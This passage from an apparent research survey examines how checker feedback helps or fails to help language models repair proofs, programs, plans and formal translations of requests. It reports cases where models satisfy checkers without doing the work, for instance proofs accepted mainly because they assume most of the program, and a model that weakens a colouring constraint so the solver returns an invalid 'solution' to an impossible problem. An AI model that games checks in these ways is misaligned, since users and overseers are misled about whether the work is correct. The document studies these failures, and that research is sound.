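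The stronger judge also rejected many correct answers, accepting only 25% of them on the hardest benchmark. This did little harm, because the rule then kept the majority answer. In Stechly and colleagues' loop, the same kind of mistake discarded a correct answer and made the model try again with a false criticism in its prompt. When the critic is unreliable, keeping the original answer after a rejection is safer than asking for a new one.

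Agrawal and colleagues did not test whether the stronger model would have done even better by solving the problems itself. If it would, the small model's answers add little, and the gain comes from having a better solver. This concern doesn't apply to a Game of 24 checker, because it can check whether an expression equals 24 without being able to find one that does.

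## Can a checker's messages repair faulty reasoning when the goal is fixed?

In Stechly and colleagues' experiments, naming the first error helped GPT-4 a good deal in Blocksworld and hardly at all in graph colouring. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried more informative checkers, mostly with newer models. In the studies below, a person or a benchmark fixes the goal, so the model can't pass by weakening it. Most of them report large gains over a single attempt. The gains are larger for errors of form, such as unreadable proofs and undefined names, than for errors of reasoning. Only one tested whether fresh attempts at the same cost would have done as well.

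### Proving that two programs agree

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked five models to prove that a rewritten program behaves like the original. The model had to supply the argument, but the goal was always to show that, for every permitted input, either both programs run forever or both stop with the same final values.

A proof in their format consists of claims about pairs of program fragments, in the form

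C ~ D : Φ ⇒ Φ′.

This means that if fragments C and D start in states related by Φ, they either both run forever or both stop in states related by Φ′. For example, suppose C adds 1 to *x*, D adds 2 to *y*, and Φ and Φ′ are both *y* = 2*x*. A solver can then verify the claim by checking that *y* = 2*x* implies *y* + 2 = 2(*x* + 1).

Fixed rules join the claims into a proof. When one pair of fragments runs after another, what the earlier claim guarantees must imply what the later claim requires. For a loop, the model must find an invariant, a relation between the two programs that holds at the start of every pass. A model that can't prove a claim may leave it in the proof as an explicit assumption.

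The checker parses the proof and tests each step against the rules. It sends the assumptions and the connecting implications to the solver cvc5. It accepts the proof if every step passes, nothing required is missing, and the conclusion is the task's goal. cvc5 follows loops only for a limited number of passes, so acceptance is not a full proof when an assumption still contains a loop.

One of the paper's examples shows the kind of mistake a formal proof exposes. Two programs compute a row of pixels. The original resets *x* and *y* at the end of each pixel, and the optimized version resets them at the start of the next. When Claude Opus 5.5 explained in ordinary language why the programs agree, it said that *x* and *y* are equal in both programs at the start of every pass of the outer loop. That is false between pixels. In one run, *x* and *y* are (0, 0) in the original at that point and (5,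 0) in the optimized version. The verdict "equivalent" was still right, and the explanation reads well, but the same statement fails the check when used as an invariant in a formal proof. Opus's formal proof instead used an invariant with separate cases for before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last.

The benchmark has 100 program pairs, each in two small languages that Wang and colleagues designed. One language uses unfamiliar symbols for ordinary operations. The other also reverses the conditions, so that a loop runs while its condition is false. With five models, this gives 1,000 tasks. Without feedback, the model wrote a single proof. With feedback, the procedure had three stages:

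1. If the proof was unreadable, the model got up to three chances to correct its format.
2. cvc5 tested the assumptions. The model then tried to prove those that cvc5 had not refuted, and could do the same for any new assumptions, to a depth of three.
3. The checker examined the expanded proof and returned a list of its faults, and the model wrote a new proof. This happened at most twice, and the best of the resulting proofs counted.

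| Model | Accepted, no feedback | Accepted, with feedback | Share of program assumed, no feedback | Share of program assumed, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.0% | over 97% | 16.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.5% | 97.5% | 29.9% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.0% | 79.5% | 77.4% | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.5% | 73.5% | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.0% | about 50% | 94.1% | 74.6% |
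| All | 56.4% | 79.7% | – | – |

The last two columns cover only accepted proofs. Qwen's score with feedback is inferred from the overall total. Acceptance rose for every model in both languages.

### Which faults the proof loop repaired

Wang and colleagues sorted the 436 proofs that failed at first by the first check they failed.

| First failure | Proofs | Accepted in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The proof did not parse | 170 | 126 (74.1%) |
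| A step broke the proof rules | 159 | 125 (78.6%) |
| A claim failed its own check | 61 | 35 (57.4%) |
| The conclusion was not the goal | 46 | 17 (37.0%) |

In 126 of the recoveries, the original proof was unreadable, so the repair at least began as one of format. The other 177 are better evidence that feedback can repair an argument. Most of these fixed steps that misapplied a rule or did not fit earlier conclusions. Proofs with a false claim were repaired less often, and proofs of the wrong conclusion least often, perhaps because the model then has to rebuild the whole argument.

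Much of Opus's 43-point rise in acceptance probably did not come from repairing faulty reasoning. Of its 200 first proofs, 58 were malformed and 23 left a required claim unconnected to the rest, while misapplied rules, false assumptions and false connecting implications each occurred in at most seven. GPT-6 Luna is a better test because 77 of its first proofs misapplied a rule, and its acceptance still rose by 33 points.

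The loop also lost some good proofs. The table shows 303 recoveries, yet accepted proofs rose by only 233, from 564 to 797. So on 70 tasks, the first proof passed but the final one did not. The second stage is a likely cause, because it replaced true assumptions with new sub-proofs before checking them. The figures imply that the acceptance rate would have been 86.7% if the loop had kept every proof that passed at first.

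The experiment included no comparison with fresh attempts. The model without feedback had one try, while the loop allowed several corrections, many sub-proofs and two full revisions. Three tries with a 54.5% success rate each would reach at most about 91% by the earlier formula for independent attempts. Some of the gain may therefore come from trying again.

### How much of the proof is the model's own

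An accepted proof can contain very little reasoning by the model. Without feedback, 50 of Qwen's 80 accepted proofs and 38 of Luna's 81 derived nothing about any statement in the programs. They assumed the claims, and cvc5 confirmed them. On the 146 tasks where both Sol and Luna ended with an accepted proof, assumptions covered 6.6% of the statements in Sol's proofs and 76.6% in Luna's. Sol wrote 93 proofs without assumptions, and Luna wrote two.

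With feedback, GLM found loop invariants far more often. It used the rule for loops in 69.8% of its accepted proofs, up from 31.1%, and the share of the program it assumed fell from 77.4% to 23.2%. Luna and Qwen mostly learned to submit proofs that passed while still assuming about three-quarters of the program. Judged by acceptance alone, all three models would seem to have repaired their reasoning. The assumed claims often contain the loops, which cvc5 checks only up to its limit, so Luna's and Qwen's proofs also depend more on the weaker part of the check.

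A proof can be wrong even when all its assumptions are true. In 542 first responses, cvc5 confirmed every assumption, but 32 of these proofs contained a false connecting implication, and 23 of the 32 were Luna's. Usually, the claim about one fragment did not guarantee what the claim about the next fragment needed.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models could do the checking themselves. Each model received single claims from its own proofs, together with the rules of the language, and judged whether they were true. The models agreed with cvc5 on 98.8% of claims, but most of the claims were true. Of the 411 that cvc5 refuted, the models accepted 27, or 6.6%. Even that rate is a problem for long proofs, because one false step makes a proof invalid and Opus's proof for the pixel programs has 87 steps.

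### Compiler errors and wrong answers

Programming loops show the same division between form and reasoning. Li and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, tested GPT-5 on 56 exercises in Idris, a rare language whose type system can express detailed properties of programs. GPT-5 solved 22 on the first try. In Python, it solved 45 of the 50 exercises that exist in both languages, so it knew how to solve most of them but had trouble expressing the solutions in Idris.

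They then tried several kinds of help on the unsolved exercises. Reports of failed tests from the exercise website raised the total solved to 27, whether GPT-5 had one round or five. A manual of common Idris mistakes, which GPT-5 wrote from its own errors, raised it to 30, and the official reference manual raised it to 34. The total reached 54 when GPT-5 received messages from a local compiler and local tests for up to 20 rounds.

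The compiler's messages helped so much because two-thirds of the genuine compiler errors in the first round were undefined or ambiguous names, and only 11 of 355 were mismatched types. Most later rounds also went into getting the program to compile, after which few test failures remained. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that GPT-5 could use precise messages to write an unfamiliar language, but weak evidence about whether it could repair faulty logic. It also can't show how much of the difference came from the compiler's messages, because the conditions allowed different numbers of rounds and none consisted of fresh attempts.

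Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, ran a similar loop with the C compiler gcc, 16 models and 699 tasks. With up to five rounds, the share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. On the tasks where the loop did better than a single attempt, syntax errors fell by 75% and undefined references by 87%. The study compared the loop only with a single attempt. It measured whether a program compiled and how closely it resembled a reference solution, but not whether it gave correct results.

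Zhang and Kothari (2026) included logic errors in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*. They took the 32 problems from the programming site LeetCode that four models had most often failed, and let each model revise its program up to ten times in Python and in Java. If the program gave a wrong answer, the message contained the failing input with the expected and actual output. If the program was too slow, the message contained an instruction to make the algorithm faster but didn't identify the slow part.

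| Error | Fixed in Python | Fixed in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | none occurred | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Crashes while running | 24 of 29 (83%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Wrong answer | 192 of 572 (34%) | 215 of 612 (35%) |
| Too slow | 22 of 118 (19%) | 24 of 112 (21%) |

Zhang and Kothari conclude that syntax and runtime errors are easy to correct. The Java crashes don't fit that conclusion, though ten of the 17 came from one model, GPT-4.1-mini, which fixed none of them. An error counts as fixed if the next version of the program passes more tests, even if it still fails some. Almost any working version of a program that didn't compile therefore counts as a fix, because the original passed no tests, while a program that already passes 99% of the tests has far less room to improve. The measure probably exaggerates the difference between kinds of error.

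How often models used a counterexample to repair their reasoning also depended on the model. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, fixed between 52% and 60% of their wrong answers. The two models without that training, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, fixed between 24% and 31%.

In one successful case, o4-mini had to find the minimum cost of making all the numbers in a list equal. Its program checked only a few target values and returned 122 where the answer was 118. The model added more target values after each of two failing inputs, and the third version passed every test. This is a real repair, but it relied on two counterexamples happening to be enough. In a failed case, all ten versions of DeepSeek-R1's program for another problem were too slow, and nine of them passed 99.56% of the tests. One part of the program repeated work on every call,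 and the message didn't identify this problem.

Zhang and Kothari did not compare revision with fresh attempts either. The comparison matters especially here because they chose problems that the models had failed to solve in earlier runs. Some of those failures would have been due to chance, so a second try without feedback would have solved some of the problems.

### Repairing a plan

Plans make it easier to see what a diagnostic contributes, because a validator can follow them one action at a time. Consider a small Blocksworld problem. Block C sits on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B. The hand holds one block at a time, it can lift a block only if nothing is on top, and it can stack a block only on one that is clear. A model proposes four steps:

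| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | The hand holds C, and A is clear |
| 2 | Stack C on B | C sits on B, and the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up A | The hand holds A |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Fails, because B is not clear |

The validator correctly reports that step 4 fails because B is not clear. But the mistake is in step 2, which put C on B. The right revision changes step 2 to "put C on the table" and leaves step 4 as it was.

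A model that edits near the reported step may do worse. If it inserts "unstack C from B" before step 4, the validator reports another unmet precondition, because the hand is already holding A. If it replaces step 4 with "put A on the table", every precondition holds but the plan no longer reaches the goal. Both edits remove the original message, but the plan still fails.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, built a loop around such reports. The plan validator VAL checks each plan, and the loop turns the errors it finds into instructions in plain English. A plan recogniser estimates which of several possible goals the plan is heading towards, and the loop warns the model if that goal is the wrong one. This gives the model some direction when every step is legal but the plan doesn't reach the goal. The model sees its earlier plans and gets at most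 five rounds.

| Model | Blocksworld, direct | Blocksworld, loop | Mystery Blocksworld, direct | Mystery Blocksworld, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 69.5% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8% | 83.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% | 100% | 43.3% | 65.5% |

The loop also translated the PDDL rules into English before the first attempt, which the direct condition did not. In a separate Blocksworld test, translation alone raised Claude 3.5's score from 65.0% to 80.2%, and feedback then raised it to 94.7%. For GPT-4o, translation added 1.7 points and feedback added 14.5. The starting scores in this test differ from those in the table, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. Still, the 14.5 points that feedback added for both models is a better estimate of its effect on them than the full gain in the table.

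The checker's messages helped little in Mystery Blocksworld unless the model could already solve some of the problems. DeepSeek-R1 gained 22 points there, but the study did not include a control that made fresh attempts without feedback. If attempts were independent, two could solve up to 68% of the problems, more than the model solved with five rounds of feedback.

*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes SOFAI-LM, a system in which a small, fast model answers first. A checker tests the answer and reports any faults to the model, which tries again, for up to 15 rounds. If the model still fails or stops improving, the system hands the problem to a slower reasoning model.

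SOFAI-LM was tested on graph colouring, where the checker listed every connected pair of points with the same colour, and on debugging programs with one planted bug, where the checker returned a failing test. With IBM's Granite 3.3 8B as the fast model and DeepSeek R1 8B as the slow one, SOFAI-LM solved 42% of solvable graphs with 25 points, while the slow model alone solved 2%. On debugging, SOFAI-LM solved 70% of Python problems and 73% of C++ problems, while the slow model alone solved 37% and 40%. SOFAI-LM also took less time on average.

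This shows that a small model with a checker can beat a reasoning model of similar size without one. It doesn't show how much the messages themselves helped, because the reasoning model had one attempt and no checker. Khandelwal and colleagues also set the models to always pick the most likely next word, so repeating a prompt would normally produce the same answer. A fair test of fresh attempts would have needed different settings.

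When the slow model took over, being given the fast model's failed attempts helped it with debugging but hurt it with graph colouring. The paper's explanation is that a planted bug needs a change in one place, while a bad colouring may need changes throughout. In an example run, the first colouring had conflicts among points *h*, *i* and *j*. After the model was given these conflicts, its next colouring gave *a* and *c* the same colour.

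### Symptom and cause

In both the blocks plan and the colouring run, the checker reports where the answer fails, and the model repairs that place even though the fault lies elsewhere or involves the whole answer. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

The tasks are railway puzzles. The model sees a picture of a board and adds pieces of track, and a simulator then moves all the cars at once. The cars must all reach the engine in the right order without crashing or leaving the rails. After a failure, the model sees up to three pictures of the failed run and submits a new layout. The detailed tests ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra three times on each of 180 puzzles.

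Terra's first layout failed in 417 cases. Its first revision removed the fault shown in the pictures in 175 of those cases (42%). A fresh attempt removed the same fault in only 70, so Terra did use the feedback. But only 43 of the 175 revised layouts solved the puzzle (10% of the 417 cases), and the other 132 failed somewhere else.

Terra failed because it had trouble finding a layout in which all the routes worked together, not because it misunderstood the board. It copied 97.2% of the boards without an error, and given a finished layout as text, it correctly predicted all four requested future states 91.3% of the time. Its success within five attempts fell sharply as the cars had to share more track, even among puzzles that were about equally hard for a search program.

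Li and colleagues also compared repair with fresh attempts using the same token budget, which none of the other studies here did. With 40,000 tokens per puzzle, fresh attempts solved 40.6%, revision with pictures 39.1%, and revision with only a notice that the layout had failed 36.1%. The difference between fresh attempts and revision with pictures could be due to chance. For this model and task, detailed feedback made each revision more targeted but gave no advantage over fresh attempts with the same number of tokens. Stronger models may do better. On a harder set of 200 puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol went on to solve 58 of the 139 it had failed at first, but the study didn't compare this with fresh attempts on an equal token budget.

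The distinction also applies to reasoning in ordinary language. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, separate the step that introduces an error from the step where it becomes visible. A step can follow from everything before it and still be the one to change. For example, the preconditions of step 2 in the blocks plan hold, so a validator working forwards would not stop there. The paper proposes also checking each step against what comes after it, but the checker it uses is a language model and can be wrong.

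A compiler's error messages can mislead in a simpler way. Kjellberg and colleagues describe a model that returns an explanation with no program in it. The compiler reports a syntax error, and the model may then try to correct the explanation's punctuation.

An unmet precondition has still more possible causes when the planning domain itself may be wrong. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) lists two: the failing action may have an incorrect precondition, or an earlier action may lack an effect it should have.

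### Which diagnostics locate a fault

Checkers differ in how far their messages narrow the search.

| Diagnostic | What it identifies | What the model must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" or "too slow" | Nothing beyond the failure | Where and why the answer fails |
| Failing test | An input and its wrong output | Which part of the program is at fault |
| Compiler error | A line and the rule it breaks | Whether the fault is there or in something the line relies on |
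| Unmet precondition | A step and a missing fact | Which earlier step removed the fact or failed to supply it |
| Unmet goal | A fact missing at the end | Which step should have produced it |
| Conflicting pairs in a colouring | Points that share a colour | Which point to change, and what else must change with it |
| False connecting implication | Two claims that do not fit together | Whether one claim is too weak or the other asks too much |

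When the fault is an undefined name or a missing bracket, the line reported in a compiler error is often the one to change. This helps explain why the Idris and gcc loops did so well. The other messages in the table at best locate a symptom of the fault rather than its cause.

Telling a model where its error is may add little by itself. In the railway puzzles, Terra succeeded within five attempts 35.4% of the time when told the type of error and the cells involved, and 36.1% of the time when told only that the layout had failed. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, found something similar in 50 short text-adventure games. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and if a command was impossible, a program returned one of several kinds of message. Every condition allowed four calls to the model.

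| Message after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| The same, with a list of possible commands | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The original message already gave the number of the failed command, so the second row adds less information than it seems to. Listing the commands that were possible at that point produced the large gain. Presenting the same information as a sentence instead of labelled fields made almost no difference.

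The list reduced the planning the model had to do. The games took only two correct steps to win, and in Ray and Goyal's example the winning command, "take spork", was on the list. In a longer task, a legal move could still fail to bring the model closer to the goal, as stacking C on B does in the blocks plan. Ray and Goyal compared types of message with each other but not with fresh attempts. They did find that, with the original message alone, neither model solved more of a set of 15 games with eight calls than with four.

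Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, also supply the correct options at the point of failure, but use them as lessons for later problems. A program finds the first impossible move in a plan and adds a short example to the prompt, such as a list of the moves allowed from that square. After 60 training problems on a small grid with walls, DeepSeek V3 solved 89% of new problems in one attempt without a checker. It solved 33% with the same prompt format and no corrections, and 45% with a majority vote over five answers. The comparison includes repeated sampling but does not equalize total computation, which would have to include the training problems.

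Kumar and Cohen correct the first impossible move because the state after it is undefined, so any later errors may only be consequences of it. This is a good reason to ignore the later errors, but it doesn't show that the first impossible move is the root cause, and in the blocks plan it isn't. Their method suits mistakes such as walking through a wall, where the model has the rule wrong and the faulty step is the one that fails.

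A diagnostic can also list the alternatives without indicating which one to choose. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), the model writes a heuristic, a function that scores states to guide a planner towards the goal. When the function fails, the loop returns the state where it failed, that state's score, and the scores of every state reachable in one action. This feedback shows how the function ranked the available moves, but the model still has to work out which part of the function produced the bad ranking.

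## Why can a missing condition pass every check?

In the repair studies above, a person or a benchmark set the goal. When the model also translates the request into formal language, it may leave out a condition, and the checker then tests answers against weaker requirements than the user's. This omission often produces no error message. A better checker wouldn't help, because the missing condition isn't in its input.

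### Two requests, one formal text

Suppose one user asks for a running order in which Ann comes before Ben and Cal is not first. A second user asks for the same but adds that Cal must not be last. If a model omits the added condition when it translates the second request into formal text, it writes the same text for both requests, and that text is faithful only to the first.

A checker computes C(x, S), which does not depend on R, so both users get the same verdict and diagnostic for any answer x. The order Ann, Ben, Cal is right for the first user and wrong for the second, but any rule that uses only the checker's output must accept it for both or reject it for both. Adding checkers such as a parser, a solver or a plan validator does not change this, because each computes a function of x and S without taking R as an input.

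Lahiri discusses an incomplete specification for finding common elements that an empty list satisfied. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for sorting. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list passes.

Their benchmark includes 182 mismatched pairs of request and specification in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves programs against their specifications. All 182 pass verification, but they come from an older benchmark that required them to pass, so the figure doesn't show how often verification misses such faults. In 62 of the pairs, though, the designers had changed only the English request. Dafny checks the same program against the same specification as before, so the result cannot change.

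Proof assistants have the same limit. In an example from *Sage* (2026), the request "Find x such that x + 5 = 0" becomes the theorem (−5) + 5 = 0. Lean can confirm the theorem, but the theorem omits both the task of finding x and the claim that −5 is the only solution. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which is about proving that fixes to real software are correct, accepts that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language.

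Parsers and provers catch ill-formed translations. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists errors such as variables with no quantifier and predicates that take one argument in one place and two in another. But a well-formed formula can still misstate the original sentence by using the wrong quantifier or predicate.

### Dropping a condition from a logic problem

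In classical logic, a condition can only rule answers out. Let Γ be a set of conditions, φ one of them, and Sol(Γ) the set of answers that satisfy all of Γ. An answer that satisfies every condition also satisfies all of them except φ, so

Sol(Γ) ⊆ Sol(Γ ∖ {φ}).

Removing a condition never removes a solution, so a satisfiable problem stays satisfiable. An unsatisfiable problem may become satisfiable, which can make an impossible request look possible.

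In a small puzzle, Ann, Ben and Cal take slots 1 to 3, one each. Ann is before Ben, Cal is not first, and Cal is not last. Cal must be second, so the only answer is Ann, Cal, Ben.

| Formal text | Answers | Solver's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | Ann, Cal, Ben | Satisfiable |
| Without "Ann is before Ben" | Ann, Cal, Ben; or Ben, Cal, Ann | Satisfiable |
| Without "Cal is not first" | Ann, Cal, Ben; or Cal, Ann, Ben | Satisfiable |
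| Without "Cal is not last" | Ann, Cal, Ben; or Ann, Ben, Cal | Satisfiable |

Whichever condition is missing, exactly two answers remain and the solver raises no error. A solver normally returns the first answer it finds, and the remaining conditions don't favour the right one, so which one it returns depends on how it searches. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the translation was faithful. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) describes a loop that treats several solutions as a sign of a missing constraint, but this requires knowing that the puzzle has only one answer, which isn't in the formal text.

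People also leave out conditions when they write problems in logic. *Logic Considered Fun* (Slaney, 2015) describes a website where students do this and a solver looks for solutions. One example encodes "Mary had a little lamb", including the condition that the lamb is white if snow is white. The solver found a solution with a green lamb and purple snow, because the encoding didn't include the condition that snow is white. The site gives detailed messages for syntax errors, but Slaney observes that the only symptom of an error like this one is an unexpected solution or no solution.

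When the task is to minimize a quantity, leaving out a condition can make the result look better, because it allows more options and the minimum over a larger set is never higher. *OptArgus* (2026) gives an example from inventory planning, where each period's stock should equal the previous stock plus purchases minus demand. If the code omits this rule, the plan can use stock that was never bought, and the solver may return an unrealistically cheap plan. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) describe the general case in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*. If a model encodes seven of nine constraints, the solver finds an optimal solution to the seven-constraint problem and reports it as optimal. They conclude that refinement cannot repair this kind of error, because the loop has no failure to pass back to the model.

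A weaker formula can be dangerous to enforce but safe to rely on. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) draws this distinction using the policy "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A strict translation requires certificates from both sides and a signed token that authorizes payments. A weaker one requires only the certificates, and the weakest accepts any valid credential. If the provider enforces a translation that is too weak, it may admit requests that the policy was meant to block. A customer who assumes only that every request carries some credential is safe under all three translations. A solver can prove that each translation implies the next weaker one, but it can't determine which one was intended. That depends on context, such as whether the service must meet a card-payment standard.

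### Deleting a condition to remove a contradiction

An added condition is easier to notice than a missing one, but a careless repair can replace it with an error the solver doesn't detect. Suppose the model writes the puzzle's three conditions correctly but mistakenly adds "Ben is before Ann". No order satisfies both this and the puzzle's own ordering condition, so the solver reports a contradiction.

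Deleting "Ben is before Ann" gives the right answer. Deleting "Ann is before Ben" also removes the contradiction, but the answer becomes Ben, Cal, Ann. Each deletion leaves exactly one solution, so counting solutions wouldn't reveal the mistake either. An unsatisfiable core would contain the two ordering conditions but not the two about Cal. That narrows the search, but only the request shows which one is wrong. The request might contain both, in which case the model should delete neither and report that no order exists.

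In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) tested how models respond to such contradictions. The models translated 77 problems, such as seating plans and timetables, into answer-set programs for the solver clingo, and could revise each one up to three times. Fourteen of the problems had no solution. In one version of the loop, the model received only clingo's message that there was no answer set, while in the other it received a minimal core, which is a set of conflicting constraints that are all necessary for the conflict. To find one, a tool removes each constraint in turn and puts it back only if the rest no longer conflict.

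With the bare message, DeepSeek-V3.2 returned a "solution" to 11 of the 14 impossible problems, compared with one when it was given the core and none when it answered directly without a solver. The loop with the bare message therefore made the model worse on these problems. One of them was to colour four points, all connected to one another, with three colours. The model weakened the rule that connected points must differ, and clingo then returned a colouring that satisfied the weakened program but gave two connected points the same colour.

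Sarkar credits the core with preventing this, but the message with the core also included a warning that the problem might be infeasible and an instruction to leave the constraints unchanged if it was. In the colouring example, the core consisted of the single colouring rule, so naming it can't have given the model much information. The added instruction may explain a good part of the difference. The other model in the study, Gemma 4 31B, invented no solutions with either message.

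A core is more informative when a program has many constraints. In another of Sarkar's examples, a valid staff roster existed, but the model's first program for it had no solution. The core narrowed the search to seven constraints: the staffing requirement for the last day and a limit on each of six workers. The model had to compare these with the request to find the faulty one. It found that it had made the staffing requirement stricter than the request did, and relaxed it.

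### Omissions in a planning problem

In planning, only some omissions can cause a check to fail. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) defines an action by its preconditions, the facts it adds (add) and the facts it deletes (del). An action is possible in a state s if s contains all its preconditions, and it produces the state (s ∪ add) ∖ del. A plan succeeds if its final state contains every goal fact.

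*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding preconditions, removing add effects or adding delete effects never creates a new plan. The same proof in reverse shows that a plan that works in the faithful problem also works in a version that lacks some preconditions or delete effects. Every action is still possible because it requires no more than before, and each state contains at least the facts it should because the actions delete no more than before. The final state therefore still contains the goal facts. Dropping a goal condition only makes the goal easier to meet, so a solvable problem stays solvable after any of these omissions.

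This holds when preconditions and goals only require facts to be true. If opening a door requires that it not be locked, and the unlocking action lacks its delete effect, the door stays locked and the problem may become unsolvable.

The earlier blocks problem shows the effect each omission can have. C sits on A, and the goal is to have A on B. The correct plan is to lift C off A, put C on the table, pick up A and stack it on B.

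| Missing from the PDDL | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A precondition | Picking up a block doesn't require its top to be clear | Solvable, but the plan can lift A with C still on top |
| A delete effect | Lifting C doesn't make "the hand is empty" false | Solvable, but the hand can pick up A while holding C |
| A goal condition | The user also wanted C on A at the end | Solvable, but the plan can leave C on the table |
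| An add effect | Lifting C doesn't make A clear | Unsolvable, because no other action can clear A |
| An initial fact | "B is clear" is missing | Unsolvable, because nothing can go on B |
| An object declaration | B is not in the list of objects | The parser rejects the file |

Checks don't always catch a missing add effect or initial fact. In a problem where B never moves, the planner still finds the correct plan even if the PDDL lacks "B is on the table".

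The faulty plans are also shorter. The correct plan takes four steps, but two are enough if the precondition is missing, and three if the delete effect is missing. A planner that looks for short plans is therefore more likely to return a faulty one. A plan validator won't catch the error, because it checks plans against the same PDDL.

Planning software sometimes makes the same omissions on purpose. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner ignores all delete effects when it estimates the distance to the goal, because the simplified problem is much easier to solve. According to *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018), most planners for incomplete models assume that doubtful preconditions need not hold. A language model that omits a precondition, by contrast, presents the simplified problem as the real one.

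Observed errors fit this pattern. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) lists the use of an undefined type, such as "cargo", among the syntax errors its loop reports. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025), a model wrote PDDL for household tasks in AlfWorld. Missing type declarations produced a clear error, and the model usually fixed them. Missing preconditions, such as having to hold an object before putting it somewhere, often went unnoticed until the agent carried out the plan. The action then failed in the simulated household, and that failure provided information the PDDL lacked.

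### Missing rules in answer-set programming

In an answer-set program, dropping a constraint never removes an answer, because constraints only forbid combinations of facts. Other rules support facts, so dropping one can remove an answer or replace it with another.

Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, use the rule that a bird flies unless it is a penguin. If a program states that Tweety is a bird and a penguin, its only answer does not include that Tweety flies. If the program leaves out the fact that Tweety is a penguin, its only answer includes that Tweety flies. Leaving out a fact has removed the original answer, which cannot happen in classical logic, but the omission still raises no error because the solver finds an answer.

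Other missing rules are easier to notice. The three-person puzzle needs a choice rule, which lets the solver give each person a slot. Without it, the program assigns no slots, so constraints that only forbid certain assignments are never violated, and the solver returns an answer with no running order. Sarkar's loop detects this case and prompts the model to add the rule. If the program also requires everyone to have a slot, it has no answer.

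### How loops sometimes restore a missing condition

Repair loops sometimes restore a condition that the model left out, which may seem to contradict the argument. Ishay and Lee give the example of a puzzle with six houses and 25 clues, in which each house has a different occupant, occupation, house type and so on. The model's first program placed every occupation in exactly one house but didn't require every house to have exactly one occupation. It made the same mistake with the other characteristics.

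Clingo reported "satisfiable", but in its answer the person in house 1 was both a lawyer and an architect, and house 3 was a loft, an apartment, a studio and a cabin. The model rejected this answer, added the missing rules and got the correct solution.

Clingo's verdict gave the model no reason to revise. Its answer was a useful example to check, and the model found the missing condition by comparing that answer with the original puzzle, which was also in the prompt. If the puzzle had allowed a person to have two occupations, clingo's output would have been the same, and the model would have been right to accept it.

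An unrelated error can also lead the model to restore a missing condition. Suppose the model forgets "Cal is not last" and also misspells Ben's name. The parser reports an undeclared name. To fix it, the model rereads the user's request and rewrites the program, this time including the forgotten condition. The parser would have given the same message if the user had never mentioned that condition. Without the misspelling, the loop would have stopped with the condition still missing.

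Whether a model notices an omission probably depends on how strange the answer looks. If the three-person puzzle lacks the rule that everyone has a different slot, the solver can put Ben and Cal in the same one, which looks wrong. If it lacks "Cal is not first", the answer may be Cal, Ann, Ben, which looks ordinary. To catch that error, the model has to compare the answer with every condition in the request. That comparison relies on the model's judgement, and in Ishay and Lee's experiments, between 5% and 37% of the answers that models approved were wrong.

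A model can also use general knowledge to supply a missing condition. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested models on 12 planning domains in which preconditions and effects had been randomly added or removed. In one setting, the models saw only the damaged PDDL, without test plans or checker output. They had to infer what each action should require and do from the names of actions and facts. The best model, GLM 5.2, had an F1 score of 0.87, which combines the share of its repairs that were correct with the share of errors it repaired. These are well-known competition domains, so the model may also have remembered some of the originals.

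For comparison, a symbolic program searched for the smallest set of changes that satisfied every test. Each test was a plan that had to either work or fail at a particular step. The program passed all the tests by design but scored only 0.49, because many different repairs can satisfy the same tests and it had no information about what the actions were supposed to mean. GLM 5.2's repairs passed only 82% of the tests but were closer to the original domains.

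## Which errors remain when the model writes the formal problem?

A formal text that omits a condition can still pass every check. Several studies have counted the errors left when the repair loop stopped. Errors that kept a text from running had mostly disappeared, but many of the texts that ran were still wrong.

### Logic-LM: repair from error messages alone

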